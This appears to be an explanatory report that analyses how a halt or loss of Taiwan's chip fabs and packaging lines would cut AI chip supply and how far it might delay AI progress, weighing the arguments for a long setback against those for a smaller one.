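# How Losing Taiwan's Chip Factories Would Affect AI Compute and AI Progress

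## How AI chips are made and what a loss of Taiwanese fabs would stop

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. The best-known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all advanced AI chips, mainly in Taiwan, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Chip factories are called fabs. If the Taiwanese fabs stopped, the supply of new AI computing power would shrink sharply, but analysts disagree about how much AI progress would slow. That depends first on which production steps would stop, because an accelerator passes through several companies and countries before it reaches a data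 center.

### From design to data center

To design a chip such as Nvidia's Blackwell GPU, engineers specify what it should do, turn the specification into a physical layout with design software, and test the layout by simulation. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the design time for a cutting-edge AI chip at a year or longer. Taiwan has little part in this stage. American firms (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) design most accelerators, and Nvidia's chips alone supply over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use, by Epoch AI's count. The engineers work from the foundry's data about one particular manufacturing process, so a finished design cannot simply move to a different foundry.

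The foundry then turns the layout into photomasks, which work like stencils, and uses them to print the circuit onto silicon wafers 30 centimeters across. It deposits a layer of material, projects the pattern onto it with ultraviolet light, etches away the unwanted material, and repeats this over hundreds of steps. Names such as 5 nm and 3 nm mark successive generations of the process, with smaller numbers for newer generations. The industry calls processors from the newest generations leading-edge logic. A wafer spends about three months in the fab at 5 nm and considerably longer at 3 nm, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Blackwell uses a 4 nm process that belongs to the 5 nm family.

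Taiwan accounts for about 90% of leading-edge logic fabrication, though the usual figures measure slightly different things. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the island's share at 92%, based on research from 2021, before TSMC had a working fab in Arizona. Epoch AI uses 90%, with a range of 85 to 95%, for TSMC's share of world capacity at 5 nm and below, including its fabs outside Taiwan. TSMC's Arizona plant is now increasing its 4 nm output (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*), so the island's share should be a little below the company's.

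For the newest accelerators, dependence on Taiwan is closer to total. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's latest TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all use TSMC's 3 nm process, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*. R&D World reports that TSMC makes its 3 nm chips at Fab 18 in Tainan, Taiwan. Arizona therefore makes Nvidia's present generation of chips, but not Rubin.

Other companies make the memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a vertical stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that HBM accounted for about two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips by the end of 2025. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply the entire market, and the largest of them has about 57% of it, according to Akimitsu's figures. None of the three is Taiwanese, but they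 send the stacks for Nvidia's and Google's chips to TSMC for the next step.

Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into one unit. TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), sets them side by side on a thin silicon layer with far denser wiring than a conventional package allows. Testing the wafer and cutting it into separate chips takes one to four weeks, and packaging, final assembly and final tests take about eight more. Epoch AI assumes ten weeks between a finished wafer and the sale of the accelerator, with a range of 8 to 14. Including three months in the fab, a chip takes roughly 23 weeks to go from blank wafer to saleable product, and longer at 3 nm.

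TSMC does about 90% of the world's advanced packaging of this kind, by Akimitsu's figures. In spring 2026 it did all of that work in Taiwan, according to La Tercera's *Por qué los chips para IA fabricados en EE.UU. deben viajar*, which cites a CNBC report. Even the first GB300 processors that TSMC's Arizona fab made for Nvidia, in July, had to be flown to Taiwan for packaging, according to Saleem (2026), in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*. TSMC plans to open a packaging plant in Arizona by 2029, an executive told Reuters. Intel already does some advanced packaging in New Mexico and Oregon.

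Manufacturers then mount the accelerators on boards, build the boards into servers and the servers into racks, and ship the racks to a data center, where they need power and cooling before they can run. These steps add to the five months. The Council on Foreign Relations article *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* counts 150 Taiwanese supply-chain partners for Nvidia's Vera Rubin system alone, and AMD's competing system relies on Taiwanese server makers such as Wiwynn, Wistron and Inventec. The number of partners is a weaker measure of dependence on Taiwan than the share of output made there, because a Taiwanese company may well assemble its servers in another country.

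### What would stop and what would continue

TSMC's wafer production and packaging lines in Taiwan would both stop at once. Losing the packaging may matter more in the first year. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips from the four big American designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025. Phones and computers used most of the rest. The same designers used 80 to 85% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, even after TSMC had expanded it. Buyers of AI chips could in principle outbid phone makers for the leading-edge wafers still made elsewhere, but they would have very few places to get them packaged.

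Residual supply is the share of normal AI chip output that would continue without Taiwan's fabs. It includes any packaged chips that Arizona, Samsung and Intel could deliver, plus accelerators from the Chinese firm Huawei, which has a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for roughly 6% of chips in 2025. Wafer figures alone overstate residual supply as long as Arizona's wafers have no packaging line outside Taiwan.

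Korean memory plants would keep running, but their HBM would pile up because it is useless in an accelerator without a processor. Memory production also depends partly on the foundries. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) notes that parts of memory chips also come from logic wafers. ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, could keep building them for fabs elsewhere.

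Existing inventory would soften the first weeks. In January 2026 Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory at cost, of which $8.8 billion was finished products and another $8.8 billion was work in process, according to Epoch AI. GPUs bring in 70 to 80% of Nvidia's revenue, so perhaps $6 to 7 billion of the finished goods were GPUs. The four American designers together spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, or about $1 billion a week. Nvidia's finished GPUs would have covered six or seven weeks of the four firms' combined needs at that year's average pace, and fewer weeks at the faster pace of 2026. This rough estimate is probably generous, because some of the finished goods may have been in Taiwan. Most of the work in process was almost certainly there, because Epoch AI estimates that about 70% of it had already entered packaging. In a blockade, partly packaged GPUs in Taiwan would be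 unusable until the blockade ended.

### Stock and flow

The installed base is the stock of all AI accelerators in working order at a given date. Analysts measure it in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one unit is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, so that they can add up different models. Deliveries are a flow, the capacity that arrives per month or per year. The two are related as a bathtub is to its tap:

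change in installed base = deliveries − retirements

If deliveries fell to zero, the number of installed AI chips would shrink only as fast as chips failed or their owners retired them. The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, and those would keep training and running models even if nothing in Taiwan was operating. A chip cutoff differs in this way from an oil embargo, because oil is consumed when it is used.

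A halt in chip production would leave today's AI systems untouched but stop the growth in computing power. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the installed base grows at the same rate, a one-year halt would keep the world from adding one and a half times as much capacity as it had when the halt began.

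### Kinds of compute, and what "delay" means

AI developers use computing power, or compute, for several purposes, and a shortage might not affect these uses equally. Training compute is for a model's final training run, experimental compute is for the trials researchers run to find out what to put into that final run, and inference compute is for running the finished model for users. CNAS divides compute in much the same way and notes that companies short of it are already choosing between stricter limits on customers, less research and smaller models.

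Hardware is also only part of what makes models better. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach a given capability with less compute. Effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = training compute × gain from better algorithms

Suppose training compute doubles over some period while better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third. Effective compute then grows sixfold. If no new chips arrive and training compute stays flat, the same improvement in methods still triples effective compute. This assumes researchers would find better methods just as quickly without additional chips for experiments, which is disputed.

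Delay means how much later the world reaches a given level of compute or capability than it would have without the loss. Any estimate of delay has to state the level, because the delay can differ between levels. Developers may reach a level on time if the chips already installed are enough for it, but reach a level that needs ten times as many chips years late. A delay in compute also may not delay capability by the same amount. A common measure of capability is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, such as 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need.

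The delay also depends on how quickly production recovers after the outage. If production stops for a year and then grows from where it left off at the old rate, compute stays a year behind where it would have been. A slower recovery makes the delay longer than the outage, and a period of faster growth makes it shorter.

### Three cases

Losing Taiwan's fabs could mean anything from a half-year disruption to the end of chipmaking there, and the effect on AI depends heavily on how severe the loss is. Three cases cover most of this range. In each, TSMC's packaging lines in Taiwan stop along with the fabs, and nobody anywhere receives their output.

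The mildest case is a six-month halt that leaves the fabs intact and able to return to their former output. A short blockade fits this case best. Ships and aircraft could not take chips out or bring in the chemicals, gases and spare parts that a fab uses up, but the buildings and machines would survive. The gap in deliveries could still exceed six months. TSMC could resume where it stopped if the half-made wafers were still usable, but it seems quite possible that they would spoil, since CNAS describes a speck of dust as enough to destroy a chip. Production would then have to restart from blank wafers, and the first new accelerators would arrive about 23 weeks after reopening. That would make the gap about eleven months, minus whatever time stocks abroad could cover. Once deliveries resumed, chips might arrive faster than developers could put them to use, which is called a hardware overhang,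 and AI capability could jump as a result.

The next case is a loss of about two years, after which Taiwanese output returns. Repairable damage could cause this, as could a long blockade or the departure of so many engineers that TSMC had to train a new workforce. This case assumes that much of the industry survives. According to CNAS, building an additional fab takes two to four years in ordinary conditions, and sometimes longer. If TSMC had to rebuild from scratch while ASML's order book was full and other countries were bidding for the same machines, two years would be about the best it could hope for.

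In a permanent loss, Taiwan's output never returns and other countries have to rebuild the supply. The most obvious cause would be destruction of the fabs, but the loss could also be permanent if the buildings survived. Wafer fabrication is almost fully automated, but engineers and technicians still oversee it and maintain the tools, as IAPS points out. An intact fab would be lost to the world's chip supply if its staff left for good and its foreign suppliers stopped sending parts and materials.

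## The argument that AI would be set back by years

People who expect a long setback argue that even if every other foundry tried to replace TSMC, new contracts, designs and factories would take years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) quantify this view in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an essay written for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy on the likelihood of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI who had earlier advised semiconductor companies. Losing Taiwan is only part of one step in their argument.

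### War as one step in a chain

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders define "transformative AGI" strictly, as AI that can do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less and is already in large-scale use. They list ten events that must all happen by 2043, estimate the probability of each assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities.

| What must happen by 2043 | Probability |
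|---|---|
| Researchers find the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in quantity | 60% |
| Chip and power production expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
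| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Economic depression does not derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The 70% in that calculation is the chance that war does not derail transformative AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 40% chance that a severe war breaks out by 2042 and a chance of about 75% that such a war would delay transformative AGI past the deadline, which together give a 30% chance of derailment. The 40% relies on forecasts of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which they adjust upward because they expect rapid AI progress to make war more likely.

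Only the 75% figure concerns what would happen after the fabs were lost, and it doesn't estimate how long the delay would be. It covers severe wars of every kind, including nuclear wars that destroy data centers and power plants or kill AI researchers. It also depends on the 2043 deadline. According to the essay, if transformative AGI arrives by then, it will probably arrive in the last five years, so a delay of a few years could be enough to miss the deadline. In an online discussion of the essay, a co-author suggested that a delay of a few years from losing TSMC might have a 50–50 chance of pushing transformative AGI past 2043.

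The length of the delay also depends on which AI milestone is meant. The paper treats the number of silicon wafers that transformative AGI would need as very uncertain, and spreads its estimate evenly over a range from under 100,000 to over a billion. It estimates that the industry could almost certainly supply 100,000 in time, but has only a 50% chance of supplying ten million and a 10% chance of supplying 100 million. Losing the main source of wafers would therefore delay AI that does most of the world's work by more than it would delay the first model able to do that work in a laboratory.

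The essay made its forecast in 2023, for a date that is still 17 years away. AI software has since improved so quickly that the essay's general timeline now looks too slow to many forecasters. Some of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, have median dates in the 2030s for AI that far surpasses humans, according to the forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*. But no system yet meets the essay's definition, which also requires cheap robots and deployment across the economy.

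Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated part of this problem. They advise readers who expect transformative AGI within five or ten years to cut the derailment estimates substantially, since a war would have less time to break out first. That advice changes the chance of a derailment much more than the length of the delay if Taiwan's output did stop early on. Removing the war step altogether would raise their forecast for 2043 only from 0.4% to about 0.6%, so a reader can reject that forecast and still accept their claims about Taiwan.

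### Why the delay would last years

Even in the paper's best case, a quick and bloodless invasion that other countries answer only with sanctions, the fabs would probably stop. The paper quotes Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, who said that "nobody can control TSMC by force" because the fabs depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers of materials, chemicals, spare parts, software and diagnosis. The paper adds that China might eventually rebuild the supply chains, but might then not sell the chips to anyone else.

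One reader objected that TSMC could hardly be indispensable. Samsung seemed to be only about one generation behind, and Nvidia had recently used it to make GPUs. The reply conceded that transformative AGI was feasible without TSMC but held that losing the company would cost "a handful of years", because a series of things would have to happen:

1. Nvidia bids for production capacity at Samsung.
2. Samsung works out how far it can get out of its contracts with existing customers.
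3. Engineers at both companies rework the GPU designs to fit the rules of Samsung's manufacturing process.
4. Samsung makes the photomasks and puts the chips into production.
5. The engineers solve the early manufacturing problems and raise the yield, which is the share of usable chips on each wafer.
6. Foundries build new fabs, since Apple and TSMC's other customers also need somewhere to go, and expand until Nvidia has its old volumes back.

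The list gives no durations for these steps, and some could overlap, because a foundry can start on a new fab while engineers are still adapting a chip. Most of the "handful of years" therefore has to come from the new fabs. The Center for a New American Security's figure of two to four years for an additional fab would be enough to cause a delay that long, at least for anyone who needs chips in TSMC's former quantities. Political uncertainty could add to the delay, because companies would not know whether the conflict was about to spread or end, and a new fab might be a good investment in only one of those cases.

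The same reply describes two situations in which Nvidia could not simply move to Samsung. In the first, set in 2023, Apple outbids Nvidia because it stands to lose about $10 billion of profit a month without chips. In the second, set in 2035, Nvidia is the richest customer in the industry but already fills Samsung's fabs as well as TSMC's, so Samsung has no spare capacity to offer. A larger AI industry would therefore not necessarily recover more easily. It could pay more for other companies' capacity, but it would also have been using more of that capacity before the loss. In 2025 AI chips still used only a small share of leading-edge wafers, so the industry was not yet close to the second situation.

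### The 20-month and 15-year figures

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* repeats two specific figures. One is that other firms would take 20 months to catch up with TSMC. The other is that global microprocessor production would fall to early-2000s levels "for perhaps 15 years". These figures measure different things, so they are not a low and a high estimate of the same delay.

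The post takes the 20-month figure from a linked report that it does not name, and does not explain what catching up means. If it means matching TSMC's technology, the figure leaves out the time needed to build enough fabs, and a rival might still make only a fraction of TSMC's chips after 20 months. Whether the figure refers to technology or output, it describes competition between chipmakers, and the post does not convert it into a delay in AI. The figure deserves little weight without the original calculation.

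The 15-year estimate comes from *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*, a 2022 issue of the ChinaTalk newsletter. Its introduction says that if war or embargo destroyed Taiwan's chip industry, global chip production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years while the world rebuilt its fabs, tools and engineering knowledge. The claim is about chips of every kind and does not mention AI, and ChinaTalk shows no calculation for it.

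The claim is also hard to reconcile with the newsletter's own statement that TSMC makes over half of the world's semiconductors, since losing a little over half of today's output would probably not set the world back two decades. The newsletter's author made a further argument in a later discussion that may explain the gap: Samsung's and Intel's fabs could not make chips without Taiwanese inputs, and replacing those inputs elsewhere would take years. If that is right, AI would also lose the accelerators that fabs outside Taiwan might otherwise supply. But this is an assertion about supply chains in 2022, before TSMC's Arizona fab began production.

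Tom's Hardware similarly writes of electronics going back "15 to 20 years", but this is a journalist's passing comment on an analyst's scenario in which war devastates both Taiwan and South Korea. It therefore also assumes the loss of most high-bandwidth memory.

ChinaTalk's interview with Eric Breckenfeld, then director of technology policy at the Semiconductor Industry Association, makes a better case than the introduction does. He said that in the worst case the rest of the world would be "a decade behind, at least", because skilled workers would be harder to replace than buildings. TSMC gets high yields from processes that nearly everyone else finds difficult, it guards the knowledge closely, and engineers from ASML and other toolmakers work beside its own. Even if a country built a fab in three years, it could not run it at capacity by then without the Taiwanese engineers. He called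 retraining such a workforce a generational effort.

Hassan Khan, a specialist in engineering and public policy, thought in the same interview that some employees of TSMC's suppliers would leave Taiwan and bring their expertise to fabs elsewhere, but he still expected a delay. Breckenfeld's estimate of a decade therefore applies to chipmaking after a permanent loss of the factories and most of their staff. AI could be delayed for less time if its developers obtained a large share of the reduced chip supply.

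### Recent warnings and conditional forecasts

Officials and analysts have recently described the danger in stronger terms, usually without saying how long the damage would last. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at Davos in January 2026 that a blockade of Taiwan or the destruction of its chip capacity would be "an economic apocalypse". *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*, a spring 2026 Financial Times column in The Straits Times, quotes him and adds that any serious disruption would bring the American boom "screeching to a halt". Jacobs's *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* reports that American security officials told chip companies in closed briefings that a blockade alone could cripple the US technology industry.

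These claims are mainly about money. Spending on AI data centers could collapse within months if there were no chips to put in them, even as researchers kept improving models with the chips they already had.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that China may believe it has a limited time in which cutting off Taiwan's fabs would significantly slow American AI development and let Chinese developers catch up. This opportunity lasts as long as the United States depends on Taiwan, and they think meaningful independence is unlikely before 2030. CFR wrote in September 2026 that a conflict in the Taiwan Strait would threaten the future of the American AI industry. Neither article includes an estimate of the delay in years.

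Former Intel chief executive Pat Gelsinger warned in 2026 that a disruption to Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy, and Taiwan's economics ministry replied that the chip supply chain was resilient, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). They disagree about how easily production would stop, and even if the ministry is right about that, a long stoppage could still do as much damage as Gelsinger fears.

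Forecasts of AI timelines that assume a Taiwan war would be more useful than any of these warnings, but few exist. The 75% from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders is close to such a forecast, although it also covers other wars and applies to a single deadline. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* calls for new forecasts and cites only discussions more than two years old. It also notes that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, leaves conflict out of its overall forecasts. The post says a war would almost certainly slow AI by disrupting access to compute, but it gives no number.

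### The premises

The case for a setback of years rests on four premises. Each could be only partly true, so the delay could be much shorter than proponents expect even if none of the premises is plainly false.

1. AI progress needs growing compute. Yadav and Reason, writing for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, call access to cutting-edge AI chips a "critical bottleneck" on progress toward transformative AI. The dispute here is over how far better algorithms could replace additional chips, and whether AI systems that do research could find those algorithms without much more hardware.

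2. Growing compute needs new chips. In Breckenfeld's words, without Taiwan "you only have the chips you already have". If compute would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year, three years without deliveries would leave the world with about a sixteenth of the computing power it would have had, before counting any chips that failed. Critics can answer that the installed base is large and lasts for years, and that developers could enlarge training runs by taking chips away from serving users.

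3. New AI chips need Taiwan. TSMC's share of leading-edge fabrication and advanced packaging supports this, but there would be some residual supply, and the dispute is over its size and who would get it. The balance between the United States and China depends partly on the same question, because Huawei has its own manufacturing chain. Yadav and Reason also point out that developers can train advanced models on chips from older processes, at a cost that they put at up to 10 or 20 times as much.

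4. Replacing Taiwan takes years. The list of lags and Breckenfeld's argument about engineers both support this premise. Disagreement centers on how quickly Samsung, Intel and TSMC's foreign fabs could expand in an emergency, and on whether past shortages are a good guide to it.

The conclusion that AI would reach a given level of capability years late also assumes that developers could not catch up once chip production resumed.

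## The argument that the slowdown would be smaller

Different people make four arguments for a smaller slowdown. Some think the world already has enough AI chips to keep going for a while. Others think Samsung and Intel could take over from TSMC. Some expect better algorithms, increasingly found by AI systems, to sustain progress on existing hardware. And people who expect decisive AI capabilities within a year or two think changes to the fabs would come too late to matter. Several of these people were writing about something other than the loss of Taiwan, so their arguments need adapting to apply here.

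### The chips already installed

A commenter in an online discussion of Taiwan argued that if the United States were at war and new chips stopped arriving, the government would "use wartime powers to take existing GPUs" from companies that were using them poorly for the war effort and give them to companies or government laboratories that would use them better. Another participant doubted that today's government could do this to companies with powerful lobbyists. A government at war might also prefer to use the chips to run its existing models rather than train better ones.

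American owners have a lot of chips to redistribute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) notes that the United States owns far more AI chips than China, and more advanced ones. Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, so pooling most of it would take only a few decisions. Old chips also keep their value when supply is short. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, discussed with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why an H100 was worth more than it had been three years earlier.

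An amateur forum post, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), includes a simple simulation of such pooling. It models a fictional American developer from *AI 2027*, whose compute normally grows about 3.4-fold a year. When Taiwan's output stops, the developer's chip deliveries fall to an eighteenth of their normal level, but the government may give it the chips of its American rivals, which multiplies its compute by 2.5. The simulation adds up monthly progress until it reaches a fixed total. In the "anti-compute" version, monthly progress is proportional to the square root of compute, so quadrupling compute only doubles progress. In the "pro-compute" version, it is proportional to compute itself.

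The post's runs are meant to show whether the United States or China would lead, but their settings also imply a delay. If the loss comes ten months into the simulation, the developer without its rivals' chips reaches the total about 12 months late in the anti-compute version and about 17 months late in the pro-compute version. With those chips, it is about a month late in the anti-compute version and hardly late in the pro-compute version. On these settings, control of the existing chips affects the delay more than how strongly progress depends on compute.

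The simulation's settings favor a small slowdown, though. The developer is only about two years from its target at the time of the loss, and its reduced deliveries keep growing 3.4-fold a year, returning to their old level in under two and a half years. Pooling also works only once. It gives one developer 2.5 times as much compute, which equals about nine months of ordinary growth at the simulated rate, without adding to the world's total.

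The argument therefore holds only if the chips keep working, somebody can reassign them, and they provide enough computing power to reach the capability in question. That seems plausible for the first year or two after the factories are lost, but much less plausible for a capability that would have needed ten or twenty times today's computing power.

### Samsung and Intel as substitutes

The reader who objected to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that "it seems weird to assume" transformative AI is infeasible without TSMC. The reader put Intel about two generations behind and noted that Samsung reached 3 nm before TSMC, but added that Samsung reportedly had poor yields and that the generation names were partly made up. When the reply explained that losing TSMC would delay transformative AI, the reader accepted that a couple of years could well be enough to miss a 2043 deadline.

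Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the most prominent person to have made a similar claim. He told a Goldman Sachs technology conference in September 2024 (Taipei Times, 2024) that a chip company needs enough intellectual property to move its production from one fab to another. Goldman Sachs' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissects the AI revolution* quotes him as saying that performance or cost might suffer, "but you will still be able to provide the supply". SamMobile (2024) also quotes him as saying there that "we can always bring up others", although he called TSMC the world's best "by an incredible margin". Huang has an obvious reason to sound calm in front of investors, because Nvidia has one main supplier.

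Some of Huang's other statements sound much less optimistic. In 2023 he said that the United States was ten to twenty years from supply-chain independence, according to Taipei Times (2023). That is compatible with his claim about moving production, because Nvidia could move to Samsung's Korean fabs without making the United States more independent. His later statement that no other region can replace Taiwan's manufacturing ecosystem, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO denies that U.S. wants to shift 40 percent of Taiwan's chipmaking capacity to America*, is harder to reconcile with that claim. He has also said that Nvidia has no alternative to TSMC for CoWoS packaging, according to a trade report that a user called fansink reposted on the SemiWiki forum. Taken together, his statements probably mean that Nvidia could get some chips made elsewhere, but far fewer.

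The present shortage also suggests that Samsung and Intel could not easily replace TSMC. CNAS reports that AI companies' leaders consistently name chip manufacturing capacity as the bottleneck, and an executive at Broadcom, which designs Google's AI chips, said that TSMC was reaching its production limits. If Samsung or Intel could easily make the same accelerators, customers waiting for TSMC would presumably have gone to them already. This isn't conclusive, because redesigning a chip for a worse process may not be worthwhile while TSMC is still delivering, but would be if it stopped. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, considers American fabs unlikely to replace Taiwanese production in the foreseeable future, but it was assessing a planned relocation, not an emergency.

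For substitution to keep the delay short, Samsung and Intel would need free capacity, packaging and non-Taiwanese inputs as well as a good process.

### Better algorithms on the same chips

*AI 2027* attributes about half of past AI progress to better algorithms and half to more compute, in a passage that *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* quotes. If the two contributions add, a freeze in compute would halve the speed of progress. AI systems that doubled the pace of algorithmic improvement would then restore the normal speed, and systems that quadrupled it would make progress twice as fast as normal, even with no new chips. In the scenario, AI eventually speeds up research 150-fold. The scenario is not about a chip cutoff, but anyone who accepts its numbers has reason to expect a small delay once such systems exist.

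The weak point of this argument is that it adds the contributions of compute and algorithms as if they were independent. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which need chips, so a freeze in compute could also slow algorithmic progress. Using AIs as researchers doesn't remove this problem. The forum post concedes that the amount of work superhuman AI researchers do is proportional to the compute spent on running them, which is why it switches to its pro-compute version at that point.

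Dylan Patel makes a narrower case in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*. He argues that the biggest gains in AI come from designing software and hardware together, and that improving the model, the low-level code and the chip in combination "turns a 2x here and a 2x there into 100x". A cutoff would rule out new chip designs, so developers could get only part of that gain, but they could still fit their models more closely to the chips they had. Patel says the Chinese developer DeepSeek already shaped part of its model's structure around Nvidia's Hopper chips. Such work would stay useful for longer if no new generation of hardware were coming.

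So far, efficiency gains have not reduced demand for chips. CNAS finds that growing demand has more than offset the price reductions that came from better efficiency. This shows that developers prefer to spend their savings on doing more, but it doesn't show whether they could make progress if they had to stop buying chips. The argument that better algorithms would make the slowdown smaller assumes that they could, and that efficiency gains would continue for years on roughly constant experimental compute.

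### Decisive capabilities within a year or two

A forum essay on whether Western governments should build up their own chip industries says in its summary, "If timelines are short, it's too late". It argues that new fabs and power plants matter over the next decade but not before 2028, so if AI takes off sooner, the location of the chips is already settled. If AI instead develops gradually and adds one to five percentage points to annual economic growth by 2030, the essay argues, countries would benefit mainly by using it widely, and it would matter little who made the chips.

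The point about building time applies only to new fabs. TSMC announced its Arizona fab in May 2020 and produced the first chips there about five years later. Losing the Taiwanese fabs and packaging lines would cut deliveries within a couple of months, once stocks abroad ran out. A critic in the discussion below the essay made a similar distinction, saying that American restrictions on chip sales in 2025 could start to affect Chinese models in 2027, while restrictions on chipmaking machines would take until about 2030. Losing Taiwan would act like a ban on chip sales to nearly everyone, so the shorter lag applies.

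Some of the essay's other claims would survive a loss of existing fabs:

- When compute is scarce, the most valuable uses can pay enough to get what they need. After a loss, leading AI developers might therefore keep growing for a time by outbidding everyone else.
- Chips with a quarter of the efficiency are still worth running for inference where electricity is cheap enough. In a severe shortage of chips, owners would have even more reason to keep old ones running.
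- Countries gain more from using AI than from making chips. They could go on adopting existing models after a loss, but only as far as the available inference compute allowed.

The essay's market argument, that chips will end up wherever they earn the most despite trade barriers, applies less well to a loss of production. Buyers can get around an export ban by smuggling or renting chips, but neither method helps if nobody is making them.

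In an addendum, the author also conceded some points to critics, calling the conclusion "very much unclear" and accepting that export controls on chips would probably matter. One of those critics pointed out that if AI speeds up its own development, a lead of two or three years in compute could be decisive. Short timelines therefore support both sides of the argument, because they would also make each month of lost chip deliveries matter more.

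*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* takes the danger of a war seriously but, like Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, advises readers with short AI timelines to give its arguments less weight. It means readers who are confident that superintelligence will be well on its way before 2030. This advice does not show that an early war would be harmless. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* treats the arrival date of transformative AI as equally important for chip controls, and says their effectiveness depends on whether it is two to three years away or a decade or more.

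A cutoff would have an effect even within a year or two. If compute would otherwise have kept growing at its recent rate, two years without deliveries would leave the world with about 16% of the expected amount. People who expect decisive capabilities in that time must also assume that the remaining compute is enough to produce them, alone or with better algorithms.

### Which arguments could be true together

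The arguments from installed chips and from better algorithms support each other, because better algorithms would let developers do more with the chips they already have. Both arguments are stronger if advanced AI capabilities are close, since the existing chips would have to last for less time. Substitution by Samsung and Intel matters mostly if those capabilities are further away, because their fabs would take several years to expand.

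An optimist could therefore argue that reassigned chips would sustain progress for the first year or two, better algorithms for the next few, and replacement factories after that. The middle period looks the most doubtful, because progress would depend almost entirely on algorithms. Developers would have used up the one-time gain from reassigning chips, and the new factories would not yet have reached full output.

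The arguments also compete for the same hardware. A chip that runs an automated researcher cannot at the same time train a large model or serve customers, and an optimist who counts the installed base once for each purpose will underestimate the delay. The size of the delay depends on the answers to these questions:

1. If deliveries stopped, how many H100-equivalents would still be working after one, two and five years?
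2. How many finished, packaged accelerators could factories outside Taiwan deliver in each of the first five years?
3. After past shortages of chips and other hardware, how long did output take to return to its earlier level?
4. When training and experimental compute stay constant, how much less compute does a given capability need each year?
5. Do AI systems that carry out research speed up algorithmic progress when the number of chips available to them does not grow?
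6. When chips are scarce, what share goes to leading AI developers, and what share to other companies, governments and armed forces?
7. How much compute do developers move from serving users to training and experiments when they cannot buy more?
8. Once deliveries resume, how many months do compute and capability take to return to their earlier trends, if they return at all?
9. How would the American and Chinese shares of the world's working AI compute change in each year after the loss?

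## How much computing power would remain after deliveries stop

### The size of the installed base

By the end of 2025, designers had sold AI chips equal in computing power to about 20 million Nvidia H100s (20 million H100e), according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Not all of them were running yet, because a chip can spend weeks or months in transit and installation after its seller records the sale. If that lag is three months, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of the year; if it is six months, about 12 million were. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale as soon as a server maker takes the chips, which would lengthen the lag.

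The stock must be much larger by now. If it has grown 2.5-fold a year since then, it reached about 40 million H100e by autumn 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom alone shipped TPUs totaling 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter.

H100e measures computing power, so the figure of 20 million H100e is close to the 20 million chips that designers had shipped by the same date only because the average chip sold so far is about as powerful as an H100. In Epoch AI's sales table, an Nvidia A100, from 2020, counts as about 0.3 H100e and a Blackwell B200 as about 2.5. Epoch AI calculates these ratios by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations, a low-precision arithmetic common in AI, by the H100's. Real performance can differ from these specifications.

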